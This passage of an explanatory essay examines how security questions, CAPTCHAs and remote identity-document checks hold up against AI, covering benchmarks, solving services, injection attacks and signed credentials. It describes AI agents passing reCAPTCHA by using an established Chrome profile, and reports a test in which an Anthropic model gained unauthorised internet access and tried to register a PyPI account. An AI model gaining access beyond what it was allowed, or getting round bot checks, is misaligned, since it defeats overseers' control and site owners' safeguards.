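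For people who cannot complete the normal process, NIST's newer guidelines provide for trusted referees, who are trained to judge difficult cases, and applicant references, who vouch for the applicant. The earlier version already allowed referees such as notaries, and NIST gave the example of a homeless veteran without documents. This seems better than knowledge questions because it also works for people with no credit history, but it takes up a trained person's time. Whether an agency can afford it depends on how many applicants need it. In June 2019, Senator Ron Wyden (2019), one of the members of Congress who had requested GAO's audit, asked CMS to estimate how many users could not manage the alternatives to the questions.

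Officials at CMS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service also complained that NIST had told them what to stop doing without explaining how to replace it. NIST officials replied that the guidance was comprehensive and that they expected agencies to use their own judgment. GAO sided with the agencies on this and noted that the guidance did not cover what to do about people without mobile phones.

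Meanwhile the agencies added more checks. The Social Security Administration limited the time and the number of attempts to make it harder for thieves to look up the answers. CMS sent a confirmation email, which shows only that the applicant controls an email address. The Get Transcript thieves had also passed an email check. NIST officials told GAO that confirmation codes did not make up for the weak questions.

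GAO recommended that the four agencies draw up plans to stop using the questions, that NIST explain how to adopt the alternatives, and that the White House budget office make agencies report their progress. Only the Department of Health and Human Services, speaking for CMS, disagreed. GAO now lists all six recommendations as implemented.

GAO closed the recommendation for three of the four agencies when there was only a plan. The Postal Service was the only one that had already put a replacement in place. GAO gives dates for only two of the six steps. The budget office supplied its new reporting rule in January 2020, and CMS's parent department supplied a plan in October 2023, more than five years after the compliance deadline and eight years after the attack on Get Transcript. According to MeriTalk, the recommendation to Veterans Affairs was still among GAO's priorities for that department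 in May 2021.

### What the 2025 ban leaves in place

The current rule is more explicit. In the July 2025 identity proofing volume, Temoshok and colleagues state that "knowledge-based verification (KBV) or knowledge-based authentication", in any form, "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification". The ban covers all three assurance levels.

People will still see such questions on government websites that follow the rule. The definition of knowledge-based verification (KBV) excludes personal details that a service collects to work out which person an applicant claims to be. A website may therefore ask for an address to find the right record, as long as it doesn't count a correct answer as proof. Under the guidelines, identity services also "MAY employ KBV" in their fraud management programmes. A service could, for instance, put a few questions to an applicant whose phone number changed hands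 last week. A wrong answer can then raise suspicion, and the service doesn't have to rely on a right one. This is a sensible way to use whatever value the questions still have, provided that services remember how often people get questions about themselves wrong.

Outside the federal government, institutions such as the Australian Taxation Office still use knowledge questions as a check in their own right. Phone lines are a natural place for the method to survive because callers can answer questions on any phone, while most replacements need a camera, a mobile phone or a wait for the post.

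Language models with access to the web are likely to weaken some questions more than others. A model can search obituaries, social media and public records for a city of birth or a father's middle name. This search used to take a person so long that most victims were not worth the trouble. The size of a monthly car payment is rarely public, so a thief still has to buy it or trick the victim into revealing it. Questions whose answers customers set themselves should therefore weaken faster than questions drawn from a credit file, at least until another breach exposes credit data.

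For websites that still ask security questions, NIST advises people to have a password manager generate a random string of text as the answer. An attacker can't easily guess this answer or look it up, because it isn't a fact about the person. But it is effectively a second password, so it is little help to a customer who has lost track of her first.

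## What do CAPTCHAs still do once software can solve them?

A CAPTCHA relies on the limits of software more explicitly than a voiceprint or a security question does, because its inventors made those limits part of its definition. In 2003, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined it as a program that sets and grades tests that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. One of the paper's examples of why websites needed such tests was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo was already using one of the group's designs, which required visitors to type a distorted word, to stop programs from signing up for free email accounts in bulk.

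The group could not prove that no program would ever pass such a test, since the human brain, which they counted as a program, passes it, so they borrowed a method from cryptography. A test counts as a CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and if any program that passes with a probability above η would also provide a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. They called this a win-win situation because either the test works and a website can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and AI has advanced. AI researchers benefited from a broken test, but an email provider that had relied on it gained little from progress in computer vision.

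The definition also implies that a test stops being a CAPTCHA once a program can solve the underlying problem. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected to solve every such problem eventually, but replied that websites could switch to different problems. Switching is easier than replacing a broken cipher, because a CAPTCHA has to hold only while a visitor answers it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. But the definition doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing that a problem has been solved, and few website owners follow research on machine vision.

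For some years, suppliers of CAPTCHAs changed their puzzles often enough that writing software to solve them rarely paid. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested a program written to defeat reCAPTCHA, a service used by many websites. The program solved 18% of the puzzles in use when it came out in December 2009. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program. The operator of one solving service, who had tried software, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time." A solver that cost $10,000 to write and was right 30% of the time had to be used more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at 50 cents per thousand puzzles.

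### From reading words to scoring browsers

Suppliers could not keep this up indefinitely, partly because the original requirements also called for a computer to generate the puzzles and their answers by a public method. An attacker can therefore generate as many solved examples as needed and train a model on them. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) treats it as a general rule that AI models can learn any task people can label at scale.

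Suppliers moved from distorted text to grids of photographs, and then to puzzles that take several steps, such as rotating an object until it matches another, but software became able to solve these too. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) found that bots were more accurate than people and usually faster. People got between 50% and 85% of the puzzles right, while the bots' accuracy ranged from 85% to 100% and was mostly above 96%.

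This result also rules out the inventors' remedy for a narrowing gap, which was to repeat the test. A program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. The number of puzzles needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between people's and software's pass rates, so if the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8, a website needs about 100 times as many. Once software does better than people, each extra puzzle removes a larger share of people than of programs.

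Suppliers responded by relying less on puzzles. In the newer systems, described in *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a script on the web page collects data about the browser, the session and the visitor's behaviour while the page loads and the visitor uses it. The latest version of reCAPTCHA, v3, turns these data into a score between 0.0 and 1.0 and never shows a puzzle. The website may then block visitors who score below a threshold, 0.5 by default, or ask them for further proof. The older version, v2, still shows a grid of photographs, but only when the background data leave doubt.

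Websites moved from puzzles to background checks mainly for commercial reasons, since puzzles drive customers away. Background checks can also draw on data from a whole visit rather than the few seconds spent on a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues detected one of four major systems on 35,786 popular websites, of which 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which works without puzzles, and 25% used v2.

Scoring did make attacks harder. Ousat and colleagues built test websites and paid seven commercial solving services to get past them. The services succeeded every time against puzzles, but only 23% of the time on average against reCAPTCHA v3. Whether reCAPTCHA accepted AI agents that operate a browser depended largely on the browser. Agents that it had rejected got through without retraining once they used an ordinary copy of Chrome with an established Google account.

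Scoring replaces the assumption that software can't read a word with the assumption that attackers can't cheaply acquire the browser history and accounts that ordinary people have. The new assumption is weak because, as Ousat and colleagues point out, the signals have to be available to everyday users, so attackers can get them too.

Scripts that check for bots without a puzzle also depend on tracking. Some websites have visitors who avoid being tracked by turning off JavaScript, the language these scripts run in, so those sites can only use puzzles. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, reports that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences solved one type of puzzle, which uses a rotated piece of a photograph, with a program based on decades-old mathematics. The program got all ten test puzzles right and took 0.006 seconds.

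### Puzzles that people still do better

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested AI agents on 20 types of puzzle and found that they performed far below human level. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. The puzzles differed, so the two results don't measure progress exactly, but they show fairly clearly that AI has improved.

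Song and colleagues also checked how models reached their answers, for instance whether they had dragged a slider along a continuous path. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, it cut the same model's success rate from 88% to 24%, and no model exceeded 45%. Their main results don't include people, so it is unclear how many genuine visitors would fail the check.

The widest gap between people and software in recent work comes from puzzles that use motion. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made three-second videos of moving dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but in the video a person sees a word, an object or a walking figure, because the dots that form it move differently from the background. With six answers to choose from, guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time. People scored 99.6% and the best agent 16.8%.

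*GestaltBench* (2026) used pictures with hidden figures, such as a zebra that visitors have to find among several images. People scored highest on one family of pictures and a model on another.

| Puzzle | People | AI models | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes visible only through motion | 99.6% | 16.8% (best agent) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hidden figures, family that favours people | 68.6% | 47.4% | *GestaltBench* |
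| Hidden figures, family that favours models | 71.4% | 88.2% (best model) | *GestaltBench* |
| Distorted text | 50% to 84% | 98% to 100% (five leading models) | people: Searles and colleagues; models: Song and colleagues |

The last row combines two studies that used different puzzles, and Searles and colleagues counted a wrong capital letter as an error.

The motion result probably overstates the protection a website would get. The agents were general-purpose models that worked from screenshots, and stronger models have come out since. An attacker could also write a program that compares successive frames and sorts the dots by direction, which is much easier than understanding the video. A puzzle that defeats a leading AI model can still be trivial for software written to solve it. In the Bern study, the script solved the rotated photograph every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds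 and got seven out of ten, and GPT-4o and Grok got one each. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a gap in current agents and don't claim that it is permanent.

Stories about individual models reveal little about what CAPTCHAs still do. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic test, the company's Mythos 5 model got unauthorised access to the internet and tried to open an account on PyPI, an index of Python software. A CAPTCHA stumped the model, which took so long to choose the odd shape out that the puzzle expired. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) compared this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a game made of such puzzles, and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Both stories may well be true, but a spammer doesn't need the most capable model, only the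 cheapest method that works, which may be a script or a person.

### The CAPTCHA as a price

Paid human solvers undermined the original idea behind CAPTCHAs long before AI models did, because the test lets humans through, including a person in Bangladesh who solves puzzles for a spammer. Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services. The typical answer came back in 14 seconds, and most services got 86% to 89% right. Wages had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010.

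They concluded that websites should judge a CAPTCHA by how much it costs an attacker. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) writes that the premise was economic rather than cryptographic from the start. That is wrong about the 2003 paper, which calls a CAPTCHA a cryptographic protocol, but it is a fair description of the purpose CAPTCHAs still serve now that software can solve them.

A CAPTCHA raises c, the cost of an attempt, in the inequality p × V > c, and for bulk sign-ups the prize V is small. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that a pharmaceutical spam message earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand puzzles, a new email account had to send 100 messages to cover the cost of its CAPTCHA. If the provider shut the account down after 50, the spammer lost money despite having solved the puzzle.

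The same price is negligible to a thief who wants one valuable account. Suppose the account is worth $200 to him and he pays $5 per thousand solutions, the top of the range that Ousat and colleagues found. Each puzzle costs him half a cent, so CAPTCHAs would deter him only if he expected to need more than 40,000 attempts for each success. Testing stolen passwords in bulk falls somewhere in between. If one password in a thousand works, again an invented number, and solutions cost $1 per thousand, he spends a dollar on CAPTCHAs for every account he opens.

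The price of solving CAPTCHAs has moved surprisingly little. In 2010 it ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The seven services in *Broken Gates* charge from 10 cents to $5, and most still charge more than $1. Software has improved enormously since 2010, but the puzzles have changed too, and a solving service has no reason to pass on all its savings. At 10 cents per thousand, the spammer in the example would break even after ten messages.

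Even a CAPTCHA that is cheap to solve can be useful if it gives a site time to bring in a better check. Motoyama and colleagues noted that Google asked for confirmation by text message only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one internet address, so most customers never faced the more expensive check. Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to buy at any price. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, similarly argues that puzzles raise attackers' costs and slow them down.

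The argument from price is weaker for invisible scoring. Once Ousat and colleagues had set up a trusted browser, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to each further attempt. The attacker pays to set up the browser and account, but can spread that expense over every attempt made before Google stops trusting them. The remaining protection therefore depends on how quickly Google does so.

### What customers pay

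CAPTCHAs also take up customers' time. In the study by Searles and colleagues, people took 18 seconds on average to solve a reCAPTCHA image puzzle, and 22 seconds when it was part of a realistic task such as opening an account. At 18 seconds each, a million puzzles take 5,000 hours. If visitors' time is worth $10 an hour, that is $50,000, while an attacker can buy a million solutions for about $1,000. A website that shows the puzzle to everyone therefore costs its customers fifty times as much as its attackers. Showing it only to suspicious visitors lowers the cost to customers relative to attackers, which is a good argument for scoring. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 over 13 months, concluded that website owners should abandon it and similar technology.

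CAPTCHAs are a much greater burden for some disabled people. The definition requires only a share α of people to be able to pass, not everyone, and von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that colour-blind people might fail tests that require telling colours apart. A blind visitor can't do a visual puzzle at all. Websites often offer an audio version instead, but that doesn't help someone who is also deaf. The audio version has also given attackers an easy way in, because they can use ordinary speech recognition software on it. Making the audio harder in response keeps out more of the blind visitors it is meant to help.

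New puzzles have the same problem. The motion puzzles require good eyesight, and the 99.6% success rate comes from participants who may not resemble a website's customers. The hidden figures in *GestaltBench* are not easy even for people who see well, since people got nearly a third of answers wrong on both puzzle families in the table.

### When the software is a customer

Most websites welcome search engines, so the assumption so far that they want people and not software was never quite true, and AI agents make it much less so. A customer can now ask an agent to book a hotel or pay a bill, and a CAPTCHA that works perfectly will block the agent and lose the sale. It will also let in a person whom a spammer pays to solve puzzles.

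Some businesses want agents as customers. Fortune (2026) reports that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents, and that over half of these developers worry about agents getting in without permission. Companies including Visa, Stripe and DoorDash have released tools for agents to use.

Banks have good reason to be more cautious. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that large US banks have found agents inside customers' accounts, usually because the customer had given them a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Morgan Stanley has begun to block other companies' agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks allow or plan to allow agents to view accounts but not move money. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents a customer had authorised from those that had got in without permission.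 A CAPTCHA can't separate the two, because both are software. The bank needs to know whom the agent works for and what that person has allowed it to do.

### Proposed replacements

One proposal is device attestation, in which a key built into a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine and its software unaltered. Faking the signature is very hard, so an attacker has to buy real devices, which cost far more than solved puzzles. But a genuine phone can run an agent, so the signature is at best indirect evidence of a person. If a device used the same key everywhere, websites could also combine their records to track its owner. An intermediary can prevent this by checking the device and issuing anonymous tokens, but then the intermediary and the manufacturers decide which devices may use the web, and people with old phones or unusual browsers may lose access.

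In July 2026, Cloudflare, which makes the widely used CAPTCHA alternative Turnstile, announced a plan to develop an open standard with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The standard is meant to let a browser show that a visit isn't malicious without giving up the user's privacy, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs*. Whether it can do both will depend on details such as who issues the proof and what they learn by issuing it.

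Signed agents would address the banks' problem more directly. The company that runs an agent would attach a cryptographic signature to each request, so that a website could recognise the agent and apply its own rules. But the signature identifies only the company, so a bank would still need separate evidence of what the customer had authorised. If that evidence names the customer, it would identify them to every site the agent visits, including sites that people now read anonymously. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer would have to register a key that identifies only her or go without a signature. Signatures would help a website admit good agents, but they wouldn't help it find bad ones, because criminals would leave theirs unsigned.

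Proof of personhood aims to preserve the original distinction between people and software. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, and gives them a credential. Cryptography can let the holder prove the credential is valid without revealing a name. An online poll could use these credentials to limit each person to one vote. But cryptography can't stop people from selling their credentials or lending them to a software agent.

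The privacy objection is mainly to enrolment, because the issuer has to collect something a person can't easily have two of, such as an iris scan or a government document. *Problems*, an unsigned web page on proof of personhood, argues that checking an identity document and a selfie collects more information than such proof requires, and that AI now passes these checks. If it does, an issuer that enrolled people this way would also give credentials to software.

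## Can a picture of an identity document still prove who someone is?

Someone who opens a bank account online usually photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. The bank has never dealt with the applicant, so it relies on the identity check a government made before issuing the document. That check only helps if the document in the picture is real and belongs to the applicant.

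### The steps of a remote check

The identity proofing volume of NIST's guidelines, by Temoshok and colleagues, divides the process into collecting evidence, confirming that it is genuine, and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. An automated check typically does this in five steps.

| Step | What the service does | What it assumes a forger cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Has the applicant photograph the document during the session | Produce a realistic picture of a document that doesn't exist |
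| Template check | Compares the layout and security features with genuine documents, and the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines | Get every detail right and consistent |
| Data check | Looks up the name, birth date and document number in the issuer's records or another reliable source | Find out a real person's details |
| Selfie comparison | Compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document | Look like the person in the photograph |
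| Liveness check | Tests that a real person is in front of the camera | Imitate a live face |

The last two steps work well against someone using a stolen licence, but a forger who puts his own face on a fake licence passes both without having to fake the selfie. The data check doesn't stop him either if he uses a real person's leaked details. The bank then relies entirely on the template check, unless it can compare the selfie with the photograph in the issuer's records.

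### Fooling the camera and bypassing it

An attacker can show the camera a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen instead of his own face. Testers call this a presentation attack. Liveness checks look for signs of these objects, such as the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen.

An injection attack bypasses the camera and supplies a fake video. The liveness check has no paper or screen to detect, and the face in the video may move naturally. A check that rejects every mask and photograph in laboratory tests can therefore still accept an injected video.

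Temoshok and colleagues require that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed, but that figure doesn't cover injection. They say that liveness checks make injection harder, because the fake video still has to look live, but that a service also has to check where the pictures came from. For example, it can look for a virtual camera, a program that imitates a camera, or for a phone whose built-in restrictions someone has removed. But these checks rely on information from a phone that the attacker controls.

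### Germany's video calls

In August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that live video identification was less secure than its suppliers claimed. German companies let people prove their identity by showing their face and an identity document on video while making prescribed movements meant to reveal holograms and facial expressions. According to *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), Martin Tschirsich, a researcher with the club, fooled six of these services, including both human operators and software, by combining several video sources with open-source software and a little red watercolour. The club pointed out that this technology was old and that he had not needed a polished deepfake.

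Tschirsich used the method to open a volunteer's electronic health record, including prescriptions and diagnoses. In principle, he could have done the same to any of the 73 million people in Germany with public health insurance.

The authorities had been slow to act on warnings. Germany's data protection commissioner had declared video identification inadmissible for highly sensitive health data in 2020, a year before people could use it to access these records. The federal office for information security had also warned about it. According to erdgeist, the government answered that it knew of no concrete security incident. After an incident occurred, gematik, which runs the country's digital health network, banned the method from the network within days. Health insurers blocked every supplier, whether or not it had a known weakness, according to Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden, a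 data protection consultancy.

The ban did not cover video identification for bank accounts, loans, mobile phone contracts or legally binding electronic signatures. Banks arguably warrant different treatment, because a bank can freeze a fraudulent account but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. The argument is weaker for electronic signatures, since an impostor could use one to sign contracts in the victim's name. Even in health care, the ban was partly temporary. In December 2022 Nect (2022), a supplier in Hamburg, announced that health insurers could again use its automated biometric check to register customers online.

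### From a week's work to $15

A keen hobbyist could have carried out Tschirsich's attack, but it took some skill. Customers of OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents, didn't need any skill. Cox (2026), the reporter who had cloned his own voice to get into his Lloyds account, interviewed the site's creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. Nazarenko started by editing passport scans by hand, and a single high-quality fake could take him a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in with whatever details the customer wanted. He added generative AI only after that.

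The site advertised its "neural networks", but much of the fall in cost seems to have come from ordinary automation, so an institution that watched only for progress in AI could have missed it.

404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs* exposed OnlyFake in 2024. The site sold pictures of fake IDs for $15 each and made them in minutes. A picture could show a licence lying on a carpet, as if its owner had just photographed it there. 404 Media used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. OnlyFake went offline after the article, but 404 Media's Joseph Cox reports that it inspired imitators.

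Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, customers generated at least 10,000 fakes between 2021 and 2024. They could choose driving licences from all fifty states and passports from about 56 other countries, and buy up to 1,000 documents at once. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. The true number of fakes is probably well above 10,000, since $1.2 million would pay for 80,000 documents at $15 each, and more with bulk discounts.

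FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, warned banks about deepfakes in November 2024. Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with documents that investigators suspected were AI-generated, and had used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often found the fakes when they re-examined a customer's documents, in some cases because of suspicious activity on the account. Those documents had passed the original check, and a bank that re-examines only suspicious accounts will not find fakes used to open accounts that show no suspicious activity.

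FinCEN recommended live audio or video checks, among other measures, two years after Tschirsich beat six video services. It acknowledged that criminals could generate fake responses but argued that these might contain inconsistencies. It also noted that some fraudsters try to avoid live checks by claiming technical problems, which is itself a warning sign.

### How many fakes get through

The best independent evidence on document checks comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. DHS withheld the error rates from an earlier round of tests to avoid helping fraudsters. Arun Vemury of DHS said only that they were "quite large", according to Biometric Update.

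In the 2025 round, DHS tested seven document-checking products on licences from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied through a government forensic laboratory. It published the results without naming the products. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one product met the minimum standard for both catching fakes and accepting genuine documents. The table shows four of the seven, alongside NIST's limits.

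| Product | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | met DHS's stricter goal | met DHS's minimum standard |
| No. 3 | under 5.7% | missed DHS's minimum standard |
| No. 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| No. 4 | over 10% | over 97% |
| NIST's limit | 10% | 10% |

Product 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents and more than 10% of fakes, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake licence as a genuine one. Product 5 followed the more common commercial approach of turning away almost no honest customers and letting more fakes through.

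Products that examine faces did better. Ten of 16 selfie comparison systems met DHS's minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best of 18 liveness checks accepted none of the attacks. But good face checks do little against a forger who uses his own face. He has to get past the document check, where the products are weakest.

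NIST's 10% limit is lenient, though given these results, a much stricter one would have ruled out most of the market. If fakes cost $15 and one in ten passed, a forger would spend an average of $150 for each one accepted. That is very little for someone who wants to launder thousands of dollars, although limits on repeated applications would slow him down. The limit also applies to the average across all the fakes in a test. A forger who finds one kind that works can keep using it, so he may succeed far more than 10% of the time.

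The other limit is that some genuine applicants are rejected. At a 10% rejection rate, a service with a million genuine applicants would send 100,000 of them to a slower process or turn them away.

### What the rules now require

The 2025 guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require a service to capture the document live and test that it is physically present, so that an applicant can't just upload a file. The service must also have technical controls against injection and analyse all submitted images and video for signs of forgery. On a video call, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face. Device attestation, the phone's signed proof that it is genuine, depends least of these measures on recognising a fake by its appearance, but the guidelines only recommend it, perhaps because requiring it would exclude people with older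 phones.

NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* explains that the guidelines address forged documents and injected video however the attacker made them, and don't treat AI as a separate kind of threat. This seems right, because Tschirsich didn't need a deepfake and OnlyFake began with templates.

The Kantara Initiative published its certification criteria for the new identity proofing volume in March 2026, and the new version of its programme covers injection detection. Biometric Update reports that services certified against the old version can wait to switch until their next assessment, which happens every three years. A service that passed the old assessment early in 2026 could therefore keep its certificate until early 2029 without an assessor checking it against the new requirements.

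In July 2026 Mexico's banking commission added face comparison to the fingerprint checks it already required for in-person transactions, and gave banks 90 days to introduce liveness checks. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes authentication standards, the customer's face must match government records by at least 90%. A match percentage is a score from a particular piece of software and doesn't measure how often the software is wrong. Still, comparing faces with government records catches a forger who has put his own photograph on somebody else's licence.

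Hong Kong's supervisor has instead let banks test deepfake detectors in a controlled trial. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reports that one of them, Ping An, achieved over 96% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases were fake, because if one applicant in 1,000 were a fraudster, a bank that accepted everybody would be 99.9% accurate.

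Jakimenko (2026) complains in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should be. But a separate EU law on electronic identity, amended in 2024, requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. The wallet would make it unnecessary to judge a picture of a document.

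### A signature instead of a picture

The chip in a modern passport contains the holder's details and photograph, along with a digital signature from the government that issued it. The government computes the signature s from the data m with a private key k, which it keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key K:

s = Sign(k, m)

Verify(K, m, s) = valid or invalid

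If a forger changes one letter of the name or replaces the photograph, the check returns "invalid". The EU wallet and mobile driving licences, which some US states issue as an app, work on the same principle.

A picture check depends on fakes looking wrong, which becomes less reliable whenever image software improves. A signature check depends on nobody being able to compute a valid digital signature without the private key, and on the government not losing that key. Either condition could fail, but better image generators don't make that more likely. A forger also gains nothing from a nearly correct signature, because it fails the check, while a nearly perfect picture may pass if the lighting is poor. Temoshok and colleagues exempt cryptographic checks from their error limits for document images, and give their highest grade of evidence, "superior", only to documents with a signature that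 a service can verify.

One problem with signatures is that signed data can be copied along with its valid signature. Many chips deal with this by holding a second private key that never leaves the chip. The service sends a random number, and only the original chip can sign it correctly. Wallets can do the same with a key stored in the phone.

Second, someone other than the owner may present a genuine chip, so the service still needs to compare the applicant's face with the signed photograph. An attacker can still try to inject a video of the owner, but he has to imitate a particular person because he can no longer choose the photograph. This makes the selfie comparison useful against forgers again, and it makes the liveness check and injection controls more important.

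The third problem is how people get the credential. If a government issued wallets based on a photographed licence and a selfie, a forger could use one good fake to get a genuine, signed credential that every bank would trust. NIST's "superior" grade guards against this by requiring the issuer to have enrolled the person in a process attended by staff.

Germany had a signed alternative well before 2022. Its electronic identity card could prove the holder's identity online, but erdgeist wrote that hardly anyone used this feature even after ten years, while the weaker video calls were common.

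### People without a chip or wallet

Some people have no passport, and many driving licences have no chip. Others have a phone that can't read a chip, or no smartphone. People who are homeless or have lost their papers in a disaster may have no documents. EU law makes the digital identity wallet voluntary and protects access to services for people who don't use it, so banks there will need another way to identify them.

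If people without the wallet can send a photograph of their document and a selfie instead, forgers will claim to have no wallet. The wallet would then be more convenient for honest customers but wouldn't keep many forgers out. Visiting a branch or post office is safer because staff can handle the document, but not everyone can get to one. Temoshok and colleagues allow trusted referees, the trained staff who handle difficult cases, to work by video. This helps people who can't visit in person, but it also exposes the referee to injected video.

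Meanwhile, more websites are asking for pictures of identity documents. Since July 2025, for example, UK law has required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, and one accepted method is to match a photograph of an identity document with a selfie. Every site or supplier that stores such pictures gives thieves another collection to steal. Stolen pictures are useful to forgers, who can make a fake by altering an authentic image, as FinCEN notes.

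An age check doesn't need most of what is on a driving licence, but a person who holds one up to a camera shows everything printed on it. A signed credential can confirm that the holder is over 18 without revealing a name, address or date of birth. Germany's identity card allowed this kind of selective disclosure from the start.

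## Why does the failure of a safeguard go unnoticed?

When a forged driving licence passes a bank's document check, the bank's records show one more verified customer. The bank can count the fakes it catches but not the ones it misses, so a worsening check can appear to be improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forgers submit 1,000 fakes a year and the bank catches 900. If the forgers then switch to better software and the bank catches only 300 of the next year's 1,000, its reports will show that attempted fraud has fallen by two-thirds.

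### What "no known fraud" can mean

When a bank such as Lloyds reports no fraud with synthetic voices, that figure depends on three others:

known cases = N × p × d

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the share of successful attacks that the bank recognises and traces to the check that failed. Known cases are zero if p is zero, which would mean that the check works. They are also zero if nobody has tried, or if the bank never recognises a clone. With 1,000 attempts, a 60% success rate and a d of zero, a bank would have 600 break-ins and could honestly say that it knew of none involving a cloned voice.

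The main reason d is low is that the system treats an impostor who passes as the customer. Several failures followed by a success might reveal a thief, since Cox needed several tries at Lloyds, but a customer with a cold produces the same pattern. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to disregard earlier failures once a user has logged in. That makes sense for a limit on attempts, but a bank that also ignored those failures in its fraud monitoring would lose one of the few traces a thief leaves. They also let biometric systems update a stored template with samples from later logins as the user changes. NIST bars voice comparison, but if a voice system elsewhere updated its template after a successful attack, it would add the cloned voice to the customer's record.

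Customers usually notice missing money, so the bank hears about the theft. But it may never learn how the thief got in, because it can refund the customer without finding out whether the thief cloned a voice, guessed a PIN or persuaded an employee to give them access. If the bank then records the loss only as "fraud", the loss doesn't count against any particular check.

Broad labels can also lead people to blame a safeguard for losses it did not cause. Kamel and colleagues cite voice-cloning thefts, including one of about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication already cause large losses. In these cases, however, the cloned voices deceived people rather than voiceprint systems.

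N can be low for reasons unrelated to the check. Lloyds said that fraudsters found other methods more attractive. If so, the bank's good record is partly due to how easy those methods were, and the record could worsen as soon as the bank blocked them.

### Tests that repeat the old attack

An institution that wants to know how often attacks succeed has to attack its own system, because in a test it knows how many attempts were made and which succeeded. But standard tests mostly use attacks that the testers already know. The false match rate, for example, leaves out clones, and tests of liveness checks can leave out injected video.

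Tests for fake speech have the same limitation. ASVspoof, the best-known series of competitions for detecting it, covered synthetic and converted voices in 2015, replayed recordings in 2017 and speech from newer neural networks in 2019, according to Kamel and colleagues. Researchers had documented replay attacks on voice systems in the 1990s, long before the 2017 competition covered them.

Testers collect attacks in advance because they have to run the same ones against every product to compare them fairly. But the collection starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, and a buyer can easily assume that a product that resists attacks from 2019 will also resist newer ones.

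### Herley's argument

Experience does little to make up for backward-looking tests, and Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. If "secure" means that nobody will ever break into a system, a break-in shows that the system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because someone may still break in later.

Let Y be the set of secure systems and X the set of systems that use some measure, such as long passwords.

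| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is necessary | Y ⊆ X | A secure system without the measure | No |
| The measure is sufficient | X ⊆ Y | A break-in at a system with the measure | Yes |

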